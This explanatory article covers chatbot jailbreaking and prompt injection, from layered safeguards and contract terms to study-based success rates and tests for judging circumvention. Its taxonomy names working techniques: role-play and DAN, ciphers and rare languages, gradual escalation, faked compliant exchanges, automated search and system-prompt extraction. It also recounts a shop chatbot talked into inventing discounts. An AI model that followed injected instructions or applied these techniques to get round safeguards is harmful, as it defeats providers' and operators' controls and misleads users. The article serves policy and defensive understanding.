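# Prompt manipulation of chatbots: what counts as circumvention, and how platform rules against it are enforced

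## What restricts a chatbot, and what the user has agreed to

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. The model can draft a letter to a landlord, repair a computer program or explain how a virus spreads, and it can use much the same knowledge to help a fraudster or a malware writer. Providers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that run these models and set the terms for using them, therefore limit what the models will do. Users can sometimes get past a limit by rephrasing a request, and providers forbid this in their terms.

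A safeguard is anything that limits what a deployed model will do, and circumvention means getting the model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Both terms are less definite than they sound. Some safeguards are much easier than others to get around with a well-worded prompt, and a user may have a contract with the chatbot's provider, with another company, or with no one.

### The layers a prompt passes through

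Providers rely on more than one safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model that the company had briefly withdrawn, uses the term "defense in depth" for combining mechanisms that each fail some of the time but together make misuse hard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with unusual hacking ability, lists similar measures. The wording of a prompt can affect the classifiers, the system prompt and the model's trained refusals, but it has little effect on account checks or on a review after the conversation ends.

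**Account checks** come before any prompt. Ordinary consumers give an email address and confirm their age, but providers may require more for sensitive work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains the company's Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals who want looser safeguards identify themselves, describe their work and attest to their own security controls. Checks can also tighten the limits. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts that the company judges to be higher risk. Users can't get past these checks by prompting the chatbot, though an applicant can lie on the form.

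**The input classifier** is a separate model that scores the prompt for signs of forbidden use. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each to detect a particular type of harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover files, web search results and material from connected services as well as what the user types, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block. A block need not end the conversation, because by default the system sends the request to a less capable model and shows a notice.

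Anthropic acknowledges that users can trick the classifiers by phrasing prompts in unusual ways. To compensate, it sets them to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A programmer's innocent question about a bug may fall within this margin and produce a false positive, meaning legitimate use that a safeguard flags or blocks. Anthropic can adjust this margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the description of allowed and forbidden content for its biology classifier and retrained it, after which the classifier triggered on many fewer benign questions.

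**The system prompt** is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Its author may be the provider or a business customer that builds its own product on the provider's model. A shop might use it to keep the assistant on the subject of the shop's goods. It can also contain safety rules. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model, the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. The company can also add instructions during a conversation, such as when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam.

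This layer is weak because it is text, like the user's prompt. Developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a user's message, but this is a learned tendency, and no barrier separates the two texts. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Examining the hidden prompt problem as we race toward a future* (2025) states that for a language model there is "no inherent difference" between content to analyse and a command to follow.

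**Trained refusals** are part of the model itself. During training, developers reward the model for declining certain requests, and it comes to decline similar ones. How similar they must be has to be found by testing. On a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek hacking help, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch. New models do not always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

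**The output classifier** scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through. The user still pays for the text that arrived before the cut. A user cannot address this classifier directly, but the wording of the prompt can affect the score by shaping the answer. OpenAI has added classifiers that inspect activations, the numerical states inside the model as it computes, so its checks are not limited to the text.

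**Later review** covers stored conversations. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that worked at first can still be detected days later. For some kinds of use, it also summarizes individual exchanges and then examines the summaries for the whole account, which can expose conduct that looks harmless one prompt at a time.

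Checking for misuse after the fact depends on a record of prompts and answers. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the business terms for the Grok models, let customers choose an arrangement under which the company deletes prompts and answers within an hour of processing and keeps no logs, even for safety purposes, which leaves no record to review later. Anthropic generally requires data retention for its Cyber Verification Program, with an exemption for some organisations' internal use, and says the purpose is to monitor misuse.

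### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Jailbreaking is circumvention in which a user words prompts so that the model does not apply its own restrictions. Suppose a provider has trained its model not to swear. A user asks for a story about a foul-tempered parrot, presses for more realistic dialogue, and gets a page of swearing. The user did this with an ordinary account and ordinary software, by describing the task in a way that did not trigger the trained refusal.

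Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. In direct injection, the user types that text. For example, a garden shop tells its assistant to discuss only garden tools, but a visitor sends a message written to look like a new instruction from the shop, and the assistant writes a sonnet about the sea. The assistant has broken the shop's instruction but none of the restrictions the provider trained into the model, since the provider allows sonnets. In practice, prompt injection can overlap with bypassing the provider's restrictions, because one message can both impersonate the developer and unlock something the provider forbids.

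A user may need little disguise to manipulate a chatbot. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a social media post about a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. At 80% the bot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which was then cancelled. It is debatable whether an hour of haggling counts as an attack, but it was certainly manipulation by wording. The limit it defeated mattered to the shop and hardly at all to the company behind the model.

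Indirect injection works through material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, someone writes a product review with a line telling shopping assistants to rank a certain kettle first. When a shopper asks an assistant to compare kettles, it reads the review and ranks that kettle first, without the shopper seeing the line. Some real examples are benign. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article about fraud against retailers with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and ignore the sample commands further down. An agent sent to that page may follow those instructions even though its user didn't type them.

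Someone who jailbreaks a model or injects text directly is using the chatbot themselves and may well have accepted terms forbidding it, but someone who writes a poisoned review may never have opened an account. The person who accepted the terms is then usually the victim, and a rule in those terms does nothing to deter the culprit. It could even be applied to the victim. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for everything they submit and every action the model takes for them, which, read literally, includes the consequences of a web page that misled their assistant. However, the ban on jailbreaking and prompt injection in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers only intentional acts, and the policy adds that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

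### Who has a contract with whom

The terms of service are the contract between provider and user. A consumer who uses Claude's website or app thereby agrees to Anthropic's terms, which include the usage policy, a list of forbidden uses. OpenAI makes its users responsible for "Content", which it defines as both what they type and what the chatbot returns, so a user who coaxes out a forbidden answer is responsible for that answer as well as the prompt.

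Developers make usage policies binding by writing them into terms of service or, for downloadable models, into a copyright licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman distinguishes these policies from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does and place no duty on the user. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite without forbidding users to produce rude text, so a refusal is poor evidence of what the contract prohibits. The user with the parrot story may have got round a trained restriction to obtain something that the list of forbidden uses doesn't mention. Whether that breaks the terms depends on whether they ban circumvention itself.

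A shop's chatbot involves the shop, the shopper and the provider, with at most two contracts among them. The shop has a contract with the provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, is an agreement between Anthropic and the shop, though it allows both the shop and its users to use the service only in line with the usage policy. The shopper has a contract with the shop if the shop has terms for its chatbot and the shopper has accepted them. The shopper ordinarily has no contract with the provider. SpaceXSI states that its agreement creates no direct contractual relationship with any end user.

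Anthropic states that its usage policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of other companies' products. This describes clearly what the company will police, but it is much weaker as a contract, because a contract normally binds only those who have agreed to it, and the shopper may not know that Anthropic is involved.

Providers deal with the gap by placing obligations on the business customer. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 holds the customer responsible for the activities of people who use the customer's application, and requires the customer not to let them bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". The responsibility clause also appears in a copy of the agreement approved for US government purchasing in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). SpaceXSI goes further and requires the customer to have enforceable terms with its own users that protect SpaceXSI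 at least as well as the original agreement does. If every business customer meets that requirement, the ban on circumvention applies to the shopper through the shop's own terms.

The shopper who haggled for 80% off risks a cancelled order, but the shop could lose its chatbot over another visitor's jailbreak, even though it broke no rule on purpose. Anthropic may suspend the shop's access because one of the shop's users broke the usage policy, and the shop must cover certain claims that outsiders bring against Anthropic over such use. OpenAI may ask a business customer to suspend an offending end user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the business is slow to act.

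### The same sentences on both sides of the rule

People circumvent a chatbot's safeguards by typing the same kinds of messages that other users rely on to get good work out of it, such as giving background, asking for a story, rephrasing after a poor answer and pressing the point. Anthropic's help page advises users whose requests have been blocked to edit the message and retry. Breaking into a conventional computer system, by contrast, usually involves something an ordinary customer never does, such as guessing passwords or sending malformed data.

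Events in June 2026 show how small the difference can be. Amazon researchers had got round the safeguards of Fable 5 with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on the model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the prompts had obtained only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during everyday coding.

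In a later post on the same safeguards, Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful use in the riskier kinds of security work differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and who authorised it. A prompt does not reliably provide that information, because a dishonest user can make the same claims as an honest one. A rule against manipulation therefore has to treat two people differently even when they write the same words.

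## Sorting the techniques users employ

Researchers classify the ways of manipulating a chatbot by different criteria, and their categories don't match. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes seven families by how a prompt acts on the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, covers only single-prompt attacks, which it divides into four families and 17 narrower mechanisms. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts prompts by how they were created, for instance whether a person wrote them or a program searched for them. One prompt can also combine several techniques, and Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of the conversations they studied more than one label.

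The techniques below are grouped by what the user does, because a rule can forbid those actions and an innocent user may also take them. The example for most groups is the model that swore in a story about a parrot, even though its provider had trained it not to swear.

### Two explanations of why wording matters

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt developed the two standard explanations in *Jailbroken* (2023), using GPT-4 and an early Claude model. Both models are long superseded, but later work still uses the paper's terms.

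Wei and colleagues call one explanation competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. For example, a user might ask for something forbidden and also ask that the answer begin with an enthusiastic phrase. The request about the opening is harmless, so the model complies. Refusals rarely follow such openings in its training text, so it then answers the forbidden request. When Wei and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers. In another test, they set rules against using common refusal phrases, which led GPT-4 to answer. When they reversed the rules, it gave no forbidden answers.

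The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge variety of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand some requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard scheme that encodes text as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64 because it had seen plenty of it, but its refusal training probably contained none, and it answered encoded requests that it would have refused in English.

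Wei and colleagues also used the two ideas to design new attacks, which is better evidence for the ideas than using them to classify old attacks. Their attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tried, including all 32 adapted from the developers' own safety tests. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor. They predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, since the conflict between aims lies in the training itself. A more capable model can also process more forms of input that its refusal training may have missed.

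Nobody has confirmed that these explanations are complete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". Many techniques involve both. The explanations can still help rule writers decide what to look for in a prompt. Techniques that exploit competing objectives usually include a visible instruction or pretext, while those that exploit mismatched generalisation may show only an unusual way of expressing the request.

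### Recasting the request

Fiction and role-play make a request look like a different kind of task. A bare request for obscenities is easy to recognise, but the parrot's dialogue looks like creative writing, where bad language may serve the work. In role-play, the user gives the model a character to play, often one without the model's restrictions, and the instruction to stay in character competes with the training to refuse. The best-known prompts of this kind are called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) reports a scrape of about 66,000 Reddit posts in March 2023, in which discussion of jailbreaking centred on DAN. Wei and colleagues attribute DAN's success to competing objectives, since it combined dense instructions for playing the character with a fixed opening for each answer.

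Users also disguise harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a paper on detecting disguised requests, separates a prompt's goal from its framing. In one of its examples, a user who wants advice on protecting their own work from piracy asks the model to act as a consultant on a film script in which a clever character has the same problem. A filter that reacted only to the script framing would block this user's request.

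Some techniques change who seems to be asking. The user may claim to be someone for whom the answer would be proper, such as a lexicographer collecting swear words or a nurse asking about a dangerous dose. The user may also claim power over the model, for example by posing as its administrator or announcing that a special mode has lifted its limits. Giarrusso and colleagues classify appeals to authority as persuasion and claims of control over the model as privilege escalation. Rule enforcers also have good reason to separate the two, because a user who claims to be a nurse may well be telling the truth, while an ordinary subscriber is almost never the model's administrator.

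Both kinds of claim work mainly through competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the typical example of a stated educational or research purpose, which strengthens the model's tendency to help and so weakens its tendency to refuse. Flattery, urgency, emotional appeals and plain insistence have much the same effect. Models learn from human writing, in which people often give in to such pressure, and Giarrusso and colleagues argue that the models learn these patterns of influence along with the language.

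### Disguising or dividing the request

Rewording means asking for the same thing in different terms. A user might replace a blunt word with a clinical one, describe a thing without naming it, or misspell it. Mismatched generalisation explains why this can work: the model understands far more phrasings than its refusal training covered. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Do Anything Now*, using jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. A ChatGPT version from November 2023 resisted most of them, but when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from about 48% to 86%.

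Rewording can also change what the user is asking for. Someone who is refused and then asks for a mild Victorian oath instead has dropped the forbidden request. The wording alone doesn't show whether a user has done this or is still pursuing the original request, so telling the two apart requires a separate test of circumvention.

Splitting divides a task so that no single part looks forbidden. The user may break a sensitive word into fragments and have the model join them, which Wei and colleagues class as mismatched generalisation. On a larger scale, the user asks several ordinary questions and assembles the answers. The standard explanations fit this larger version less well, since the model may have been right to answer each question. The model never receives the whole task, and if the user spreads the questions over several conversations or chatbots, neither does any safeguard that checks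 only one conversation. Programmers routinely divide problems in the same way, because writing small functions is good practice.

Some users change the form of a request but keep its meaning recoverable, either by writing in a language with little text online, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, or by using a cipher, Morse code or Base64. This is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. A model too weak to decode the message produces something harmless, while a stronger one may comply if its refusal training doesn't cover that form. Encoded text is usually easy to spot, though someone has to decode it to learn what it contains. Writing in Zulu is weak evidence of circumvention, since the user is most likely a Zulu speaker.

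### Instructions that compete with the provider's

Some users try to replace earlier instructions, for example by declaring the existing rules void or writing as though the message came from the developer. This is direct prompt injection when it overrides a business customer's instructions, as with the garden shop's assistant that wrote a sonnet. It works through competing objectives, because the model has learned to follow instructions and has only a learned preference for whose instructions come first. Ordinary users often replace their own earlier instructions, as when a cook asks for a vegetarian menu and then remembers that the guests eat fish. The attempt is suspicious when the user tries to cancel rules that someone else set.

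Other users dictate the form of the answer and leave the rules alone. They may ask for a table, a piece of code or a filled-in record, or put the request inside a similar structure. Following the format then conflicts with refusing, because an apology doesn't fit in the cells of a table. Wei and colleagues also list unusual output formats under mismatched generalisation, since refusal training may have contained few of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey that breaks prompt injections down into their parts, divides the MLCommons category "wrappers and schemas" among several of its own, including disguise as structured data and padding with filler text.

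System prompt extraction targets the hidden instructions themselves, which in a shop's chatbot might include the largest discount it may give. Users borrow methods from the other families, such as asking for a summary or translation of the text, or claiming to be the developer. The idea of competing objectives fits this case well, because the model has learned to answer questions about any text it is given but must make an exception for its system prompt. Many people who ask for the prompt just want to know why the chatbot won't discuss something. When Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise manipulation, they excluded attempts to extract the system prompt or its secrets because they considered judging malicious intent in such cases subjective.

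### Length, persistence and automated search

Gradual escalation spreads the request over many turns. The user with the parrot might begin with a grumpy bird and then repeatedly ask for saltier language. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so each step departs only slightly from what it has already written, even if the last reply is far from anything it would have given at the start. Its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies competes with its tendency to refuse. Defences that check one message at a time miss this because each message may be unobjectionable on its own. Escalation also resembles ordinary work on a long project, in which a writer asks for a draft and then pushes for something bolder.

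Users exploit very long contexts in two ways. They can bury a request in other material so that the prompt no longer resembles the short requests in refusal training, which is a form of mismatched generalisation. They can also fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests. Models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, an ability people use legitimately when they paste in ten correctly formatted invoices and ask for an eleventh. In the invented exchanges, the pattern is compliance, which competes with the model's training to refuse.

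Automated search is a way of finding prompts, so the prompts it produces can belong to any of the other families. Chu and colleagues describe the main types. Some programs use the model's internal calculations to find a string of characters, often one that looks like gibberish, that makes a forbidden answer more likely. These programs need access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Others need only ordinary access to a chatbot. One language model writes a prompt, another scores the chatbot's reply, and the first tries again using the score. The resulting prompts are readable prose that a person could have written.

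Users searching for a prompt that works also benefit from chance, because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness and may answer a prompt they refused earlier. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested this on Llama 2, a small model from 2023. They sent it 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without changing the original wording. A single attempt had produced no successes, but after 100 attempts the stricter of their automated judges found a harmful answer for half of the requests.

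### Which families still work

Results from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to current models. Chu and colleagues, for example, found that all 17 of their methods had a strong effect, but the models they tested included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Figures from 2025 and 2026 show larger differences between the families.

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then in disguise. Disguise raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and structured wrappers 32.8%. Encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the surface of the text produced between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly more than plain requests did. Disguise made the most difference to the requests that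 the models refused most reliably when asked plainly. Unsafe answers to requests about violent crime rose from 1.6% to 16.7%.

These figures are more reliable as a ranking than as precise rates. When the researchers checked the automated judge against human labels, they found it had marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones, perhaps because they recognised the disguise, or because they or the judge failed to understand the text. The three smaller models did much worse, with safe answers falling by about 21 percentage points. The benchmark left out multi-turn conversations and attempts to extract system prompts. It tested open-weight models, so the results don't show how well a commercial chatbot protected by classifiers would perform.

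Giarrusso and colleagues included multi-turn conversations, though against a much weaker target. They had 48 master's students in Rome try to manipulate Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and collected 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Among the hand-written techniques, a family covering escalation, invented examples and false premises succeeded most often, at 17.2%, and encoding and obfuscation least often, at 9.4%. Plain requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. Of the 36 conversations that used gradual escalation alone, 12 succeeded. That sample is too small to establish a rate for any other model, but it is a reason not to rely on single-prompt tests alone.

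*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three recent commercial versions of Claude and counts an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges rule the answer harmful. Two techniques were run against all three models, persuasion and a search in which a program keeps the promising prompts and drops the rest. Their combined success rate was 2.7% on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Families of techniques based on persuasion or on adjusting to the model's replies accounted for 94% of all successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% against Fable 5, although these shares also depend on how many attempts each family received. A 3% success rate would discourage someone typing by hand, but is less of an obstacle to someone using a program that can make a thousand attempts.

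Persuasion also did well in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. It had the highest success rate of eight methods, 52.7%, when a language model judged the answers, though they had not established that judge's accuracy and the three target models were small. Their more useful result shows how much the success rate depends on what researchers count as success. Translating requests into rare languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but in only 2.7% under the language model's stricter judgment. For one of the target models, 31 of 50 answers merely translated the request back into English. A provider or court presented with a high success rate should therefore ask what counted as success.

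Encodings still matter. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembles 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 rely on ciphers. This is compatible with the findings of Maple and colleagues, who applied known disguises one at a time, whereas the experts' jailbreaks range from single techniques to combinations of several. A cipher that covers both prompt and answer may also hide them from a classifier, a safeguard that a bare downloaded model lacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* proposes that techniques which fail separately can succeed together because the combination is less like anything in the refusal training.

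### Who manipulates chatbots, and for what

Trying to get past a refusal is common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of those who answered the question, 231 (about 28%) had tried at least once to make the chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused, and roughly half of these had done so several times. Men were over-represented (168 men and 60 women), while age made no statistically significant difference.

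Their motives were mostly mild. Respondents mentioned exploring the chatbot's limits 129 times, entertainment 121 times and getting specific information 120 times, and some gave more than one reason. One was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another believed the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request and saw nothing wrong with persisting. Grosse and Ebert ask whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for much of this. The survey question covers any attempt to get past a refusal, even a mistaken one, so the 28% measures how many people push back and is a poor measure of how many break a provider's rules. The answers are also self-reported, and people who wanted help with a crime had some reason not to mention it.

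Studies of conversation records don't depend on self-reporting, but they need a definition of a jailbreak. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined about 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. They counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones, together about 5% of the total. They classified a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automated tool scored both the user's and the chatbot's text as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text scored as toxic. This method would count an exchange of crude jokes as a jailbreak but miss a polite request for malware.

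The collections are not typical either. Two come from contests at the DEF CON hacking conference, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that anonymous public platforms attract a higher rate of jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. The 5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often users of ChatGPT or Claude attempt jailbreaks. Providers hold the records that would show this, but privacy restrictions keep researchers from using them.

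Creo and colleagues also compared the language in a sample of about 104,000 conversations. The supposed jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chats on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Given how the researchers defined a jailbreak, this may mainly show that rude conversations are no more elaborate than polite ones. Still, the result is consistent with the survey's description of people who push back in everyday language.

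A smaller group writes elaborate prompts and shares them. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text), about one and a half times the length of the other prompts. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 shared only one, and 28 had refined their prompts for more than 100 days. Jailbreaks made up about 9% of the collection, a share that reflects the choice of forums, some of which existed only for sharing jailbreaks.

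Shared prompts spread because they are reusable. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, partly from a website where visitors voted on which prompts worked. They distinguish the exploit, text meant to loosen the model's restrictions, from the payload, the actual request. In a reusable jailbreak, the exploit stays the same and each user inserts a payload. Someone who copies one needs no skill and may not understand how it works, so a long, sophisticated prompt is weak evidence that the user is skilled. Piet and colleagues also found that shared exploits changed gradually over the period, which gives a provider some chance of recognising a new one by its similarity to the previous one.

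The people who write the sophisticated prompts in expert collections are thus largely different from those in the British survey who simply kept trying. A clause that forbids every attempt to get past a refusal would cover more than a quarter of the survey's regular users, most of whom made such attempts for amusement, for information or to learn the chatbot's limits.

### What the text alone reveals

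Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of them, or 78.0% when it also had the researchers' list of techniques. The test included no innocent conversations, so it doesn't show how many innocent users GPT-5 would wrongly flag. GPT-5 did much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the list and the chatbot's earlier replies, it found on average only about a quarter of the technique families that the researchers had marked. A rule that attached different consequences to different families would therefore be hard to apply automatically.

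The table separates what a reader can see in a prompt from what the reader would still have to find out.

| Family | What it exploits | Does the text alone reveal it? | Common innocent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction and role-play | Competing objectives: finishing the story or staying in character against refusing | The frame is plain, the purpose often isn't | Novels, scripts, games, rehearsing a difficult conversation |
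| Claimed identity or authority | Competing objectives: helping someone with a good reason against refusing | The claim is plain, its truth isn't; a claim to control the model is more telling | Nurses, teachers or security staff explaining their work |
| Rewording and euphemism | Mismatched generalisation: phrasings that refusal training missed | Rarely in one prompt; a series of rewordings after a refusal is visible, but ambiguous | Clarifying a question after a poor answer |
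| Splitting a task | Mismatched generalisation for split words; for larger tasks, the model never receives the whole | Seldom, unless the parts appear together | Dividing a program or an essay into steps |
| Gradual escalation | Competing objectives: consistency with the conversation against refusing | Only in the conversation as a whole | Developing a draft by degrees |
| Unusual languages or encodings | Mismatched generalisation: forms the model can read but seldom learned to refuse | An encoding is plain, its content only after decoding | Writing in one's own language, repairing encoded data |
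| Replacing earlier instructions | Competing objectives: following the newest instruction against following the provider's or developer's | Often, if the user tries to cancel someone else's rules or poses as the developer | Changing one's mind, testing one's own chatbot |
| Dictating the form of the answer | Mainly competing objectives: keeping to the format against refusing | The format is plain, the purpose often isn't | Tables, code, standard letters |
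| Very long contexts | Both: invented examples set a pattern of compliance, and bulk makes the prompt unlike refusal training | Invented exchanges are visible on inspection; a buried request is easy to miss | Long documents, worked examples to imitate |
| Automated search | Repeated chances, plus whatever the resulting wording exploits | Gibberish strings do, fluent prose doesn't; the number of attempts shows in account records | Developers testing their own product |
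| Extraction of the system prompt | Competing objectives: answering questions about a text against keeping it secret | A direct request does, but not the reason for it | Finding out which rules the chatbot follows |

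## Deciding whether a prompt counts as circumvention

A reviewer enforcing a rule against circumvention must use the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and perhaps some account details to decide whether the user broke the rule. The reviewer could consider the prompt's wording, the user's aim, the model's output, whether the provider had given permission, or whether the user knew of the restriction. These five tests often lead to different decisions about the same conversation.

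### What each test gets wrong

A wording test counts a prompt as circumvention if it uses a listed technique, such as role-play or encoded text. The reviewer needs only the message, and software can do much of the sorting. But a lot of ordinary writing also fits the lists. The AI 100-2 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, from the US standards agency NIST (2025), includes synonyms, less common languages and instructions about the style of the answer. A user who asks for tax law to be explained in simple, unprofessional language has done something close to what NIST calls style injection. The test can also miss circumvention, because anyone who has read the list can avoid its techniques, and someone who splits a forbidden task into ordinary questions may use no suspicious wording.

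A purpose test classifies a prompt by what the user was trying to do, which can mean either the immediate aim of getting past a restriction or the reason for wanting to get past it. A security researcher may break a safeguard so that the provider can repair it, while a bored teenager may extract dangerous instructions for amusement. Both have circumvented the safeguard if the immediate aim counts, but neither has if only a harmful reason counts, even though the teenager can now post the instructions online. A reviewer can't observe either kind of purpose directly, and the people with the worst purposes have the most reason to hide them. Reviewers can normally judge only how a user's intentions appear, which is the standard NIST uses when it suggests that providers ban or otherwise act against users "if their intentions appear malicious".

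An output test looks at whether the model produced something that its safeguards exist to prevent. The output is recorded, so nobody has to guess at the user's motives. But the verdict then depends on how the model responds as well as on what the user does. Under this test, a determined attacker who fails has not broken the rule, while a user who asks an innocent question and gets a forbidden answer has. Because answers vary by chance, two people could send the same prompt and only one would break the rule. Some classifiers also have a safety margin, which means they block some harmless requests. If a programmer rewords a blocked question about a bug and gets a harmless answer, they have got past a safeguard without obtaining anything it exists to prevent.

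Permission is a familiar test in conventional computer security, where a signed agreement can distinguish authorised testing from a break-in. The test suits people who knowingly attack a chatbot's safeguards. It is of little use for anyone else, because providers invite customers to type prompts, and nobody seeks approval before rephrasing a question. To decide which prompts need permission, a reviewer needs some other way of recognising circumvention. It can also be unclear whose permission counts. A shop can let a tester override the shop's own instructions to its chatbot, but it can't waive the provider's restrictions.

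Under a knowledge test, users break the rule only if they knew of the restriction or plainly should have known. This protects people who get past a safeguard by accident. The best evidence of knowledge is often an earlier refusal in the same conversation, though models also refuse requests that the terms allow. The test also favors skilled users, because an expert who words the first prompt well never gets a refusal, while an innocent user who phrases a question badly may get several.

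### What the formal definitions count

NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user. This is a purpose test of the first kind, so an attempt can count as a jailbreak even if it fails and the user doesn't want to hurt anyone.

NIST is less consistent about a related term, misuse enablement. In the main text, the attacker "seeks to deliberately circumvent" technical restrictions imposed by the system's owner, but the glossary omits "deliberately". A company that copied the glossary entry into its rules could therefore penalise accidental circumvention, which the main text excludes. NIST also declines to specify kinds of misuse, because the same techniques work for many of them. That suits a catalogue of techniques, but it gives a reviewer no basis for treating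 profanity differently from malware.

The other standard reference is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition as drawing on thousands of real incidents. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing, this edition defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and jailbreaking as direct injection intended to make the model violate its safety protocols. OWASP's earlier text, which *OWASP LLM01* reproduces, defined jailbreaking by its result, which was that the model would "disregard its safety protocols entirely". Taken literally, the earlier definition would exclude the parrot story, since the model swore but kept its other restrictions. The newer one would include it if the user had set out to defeat the ban on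 swearing.

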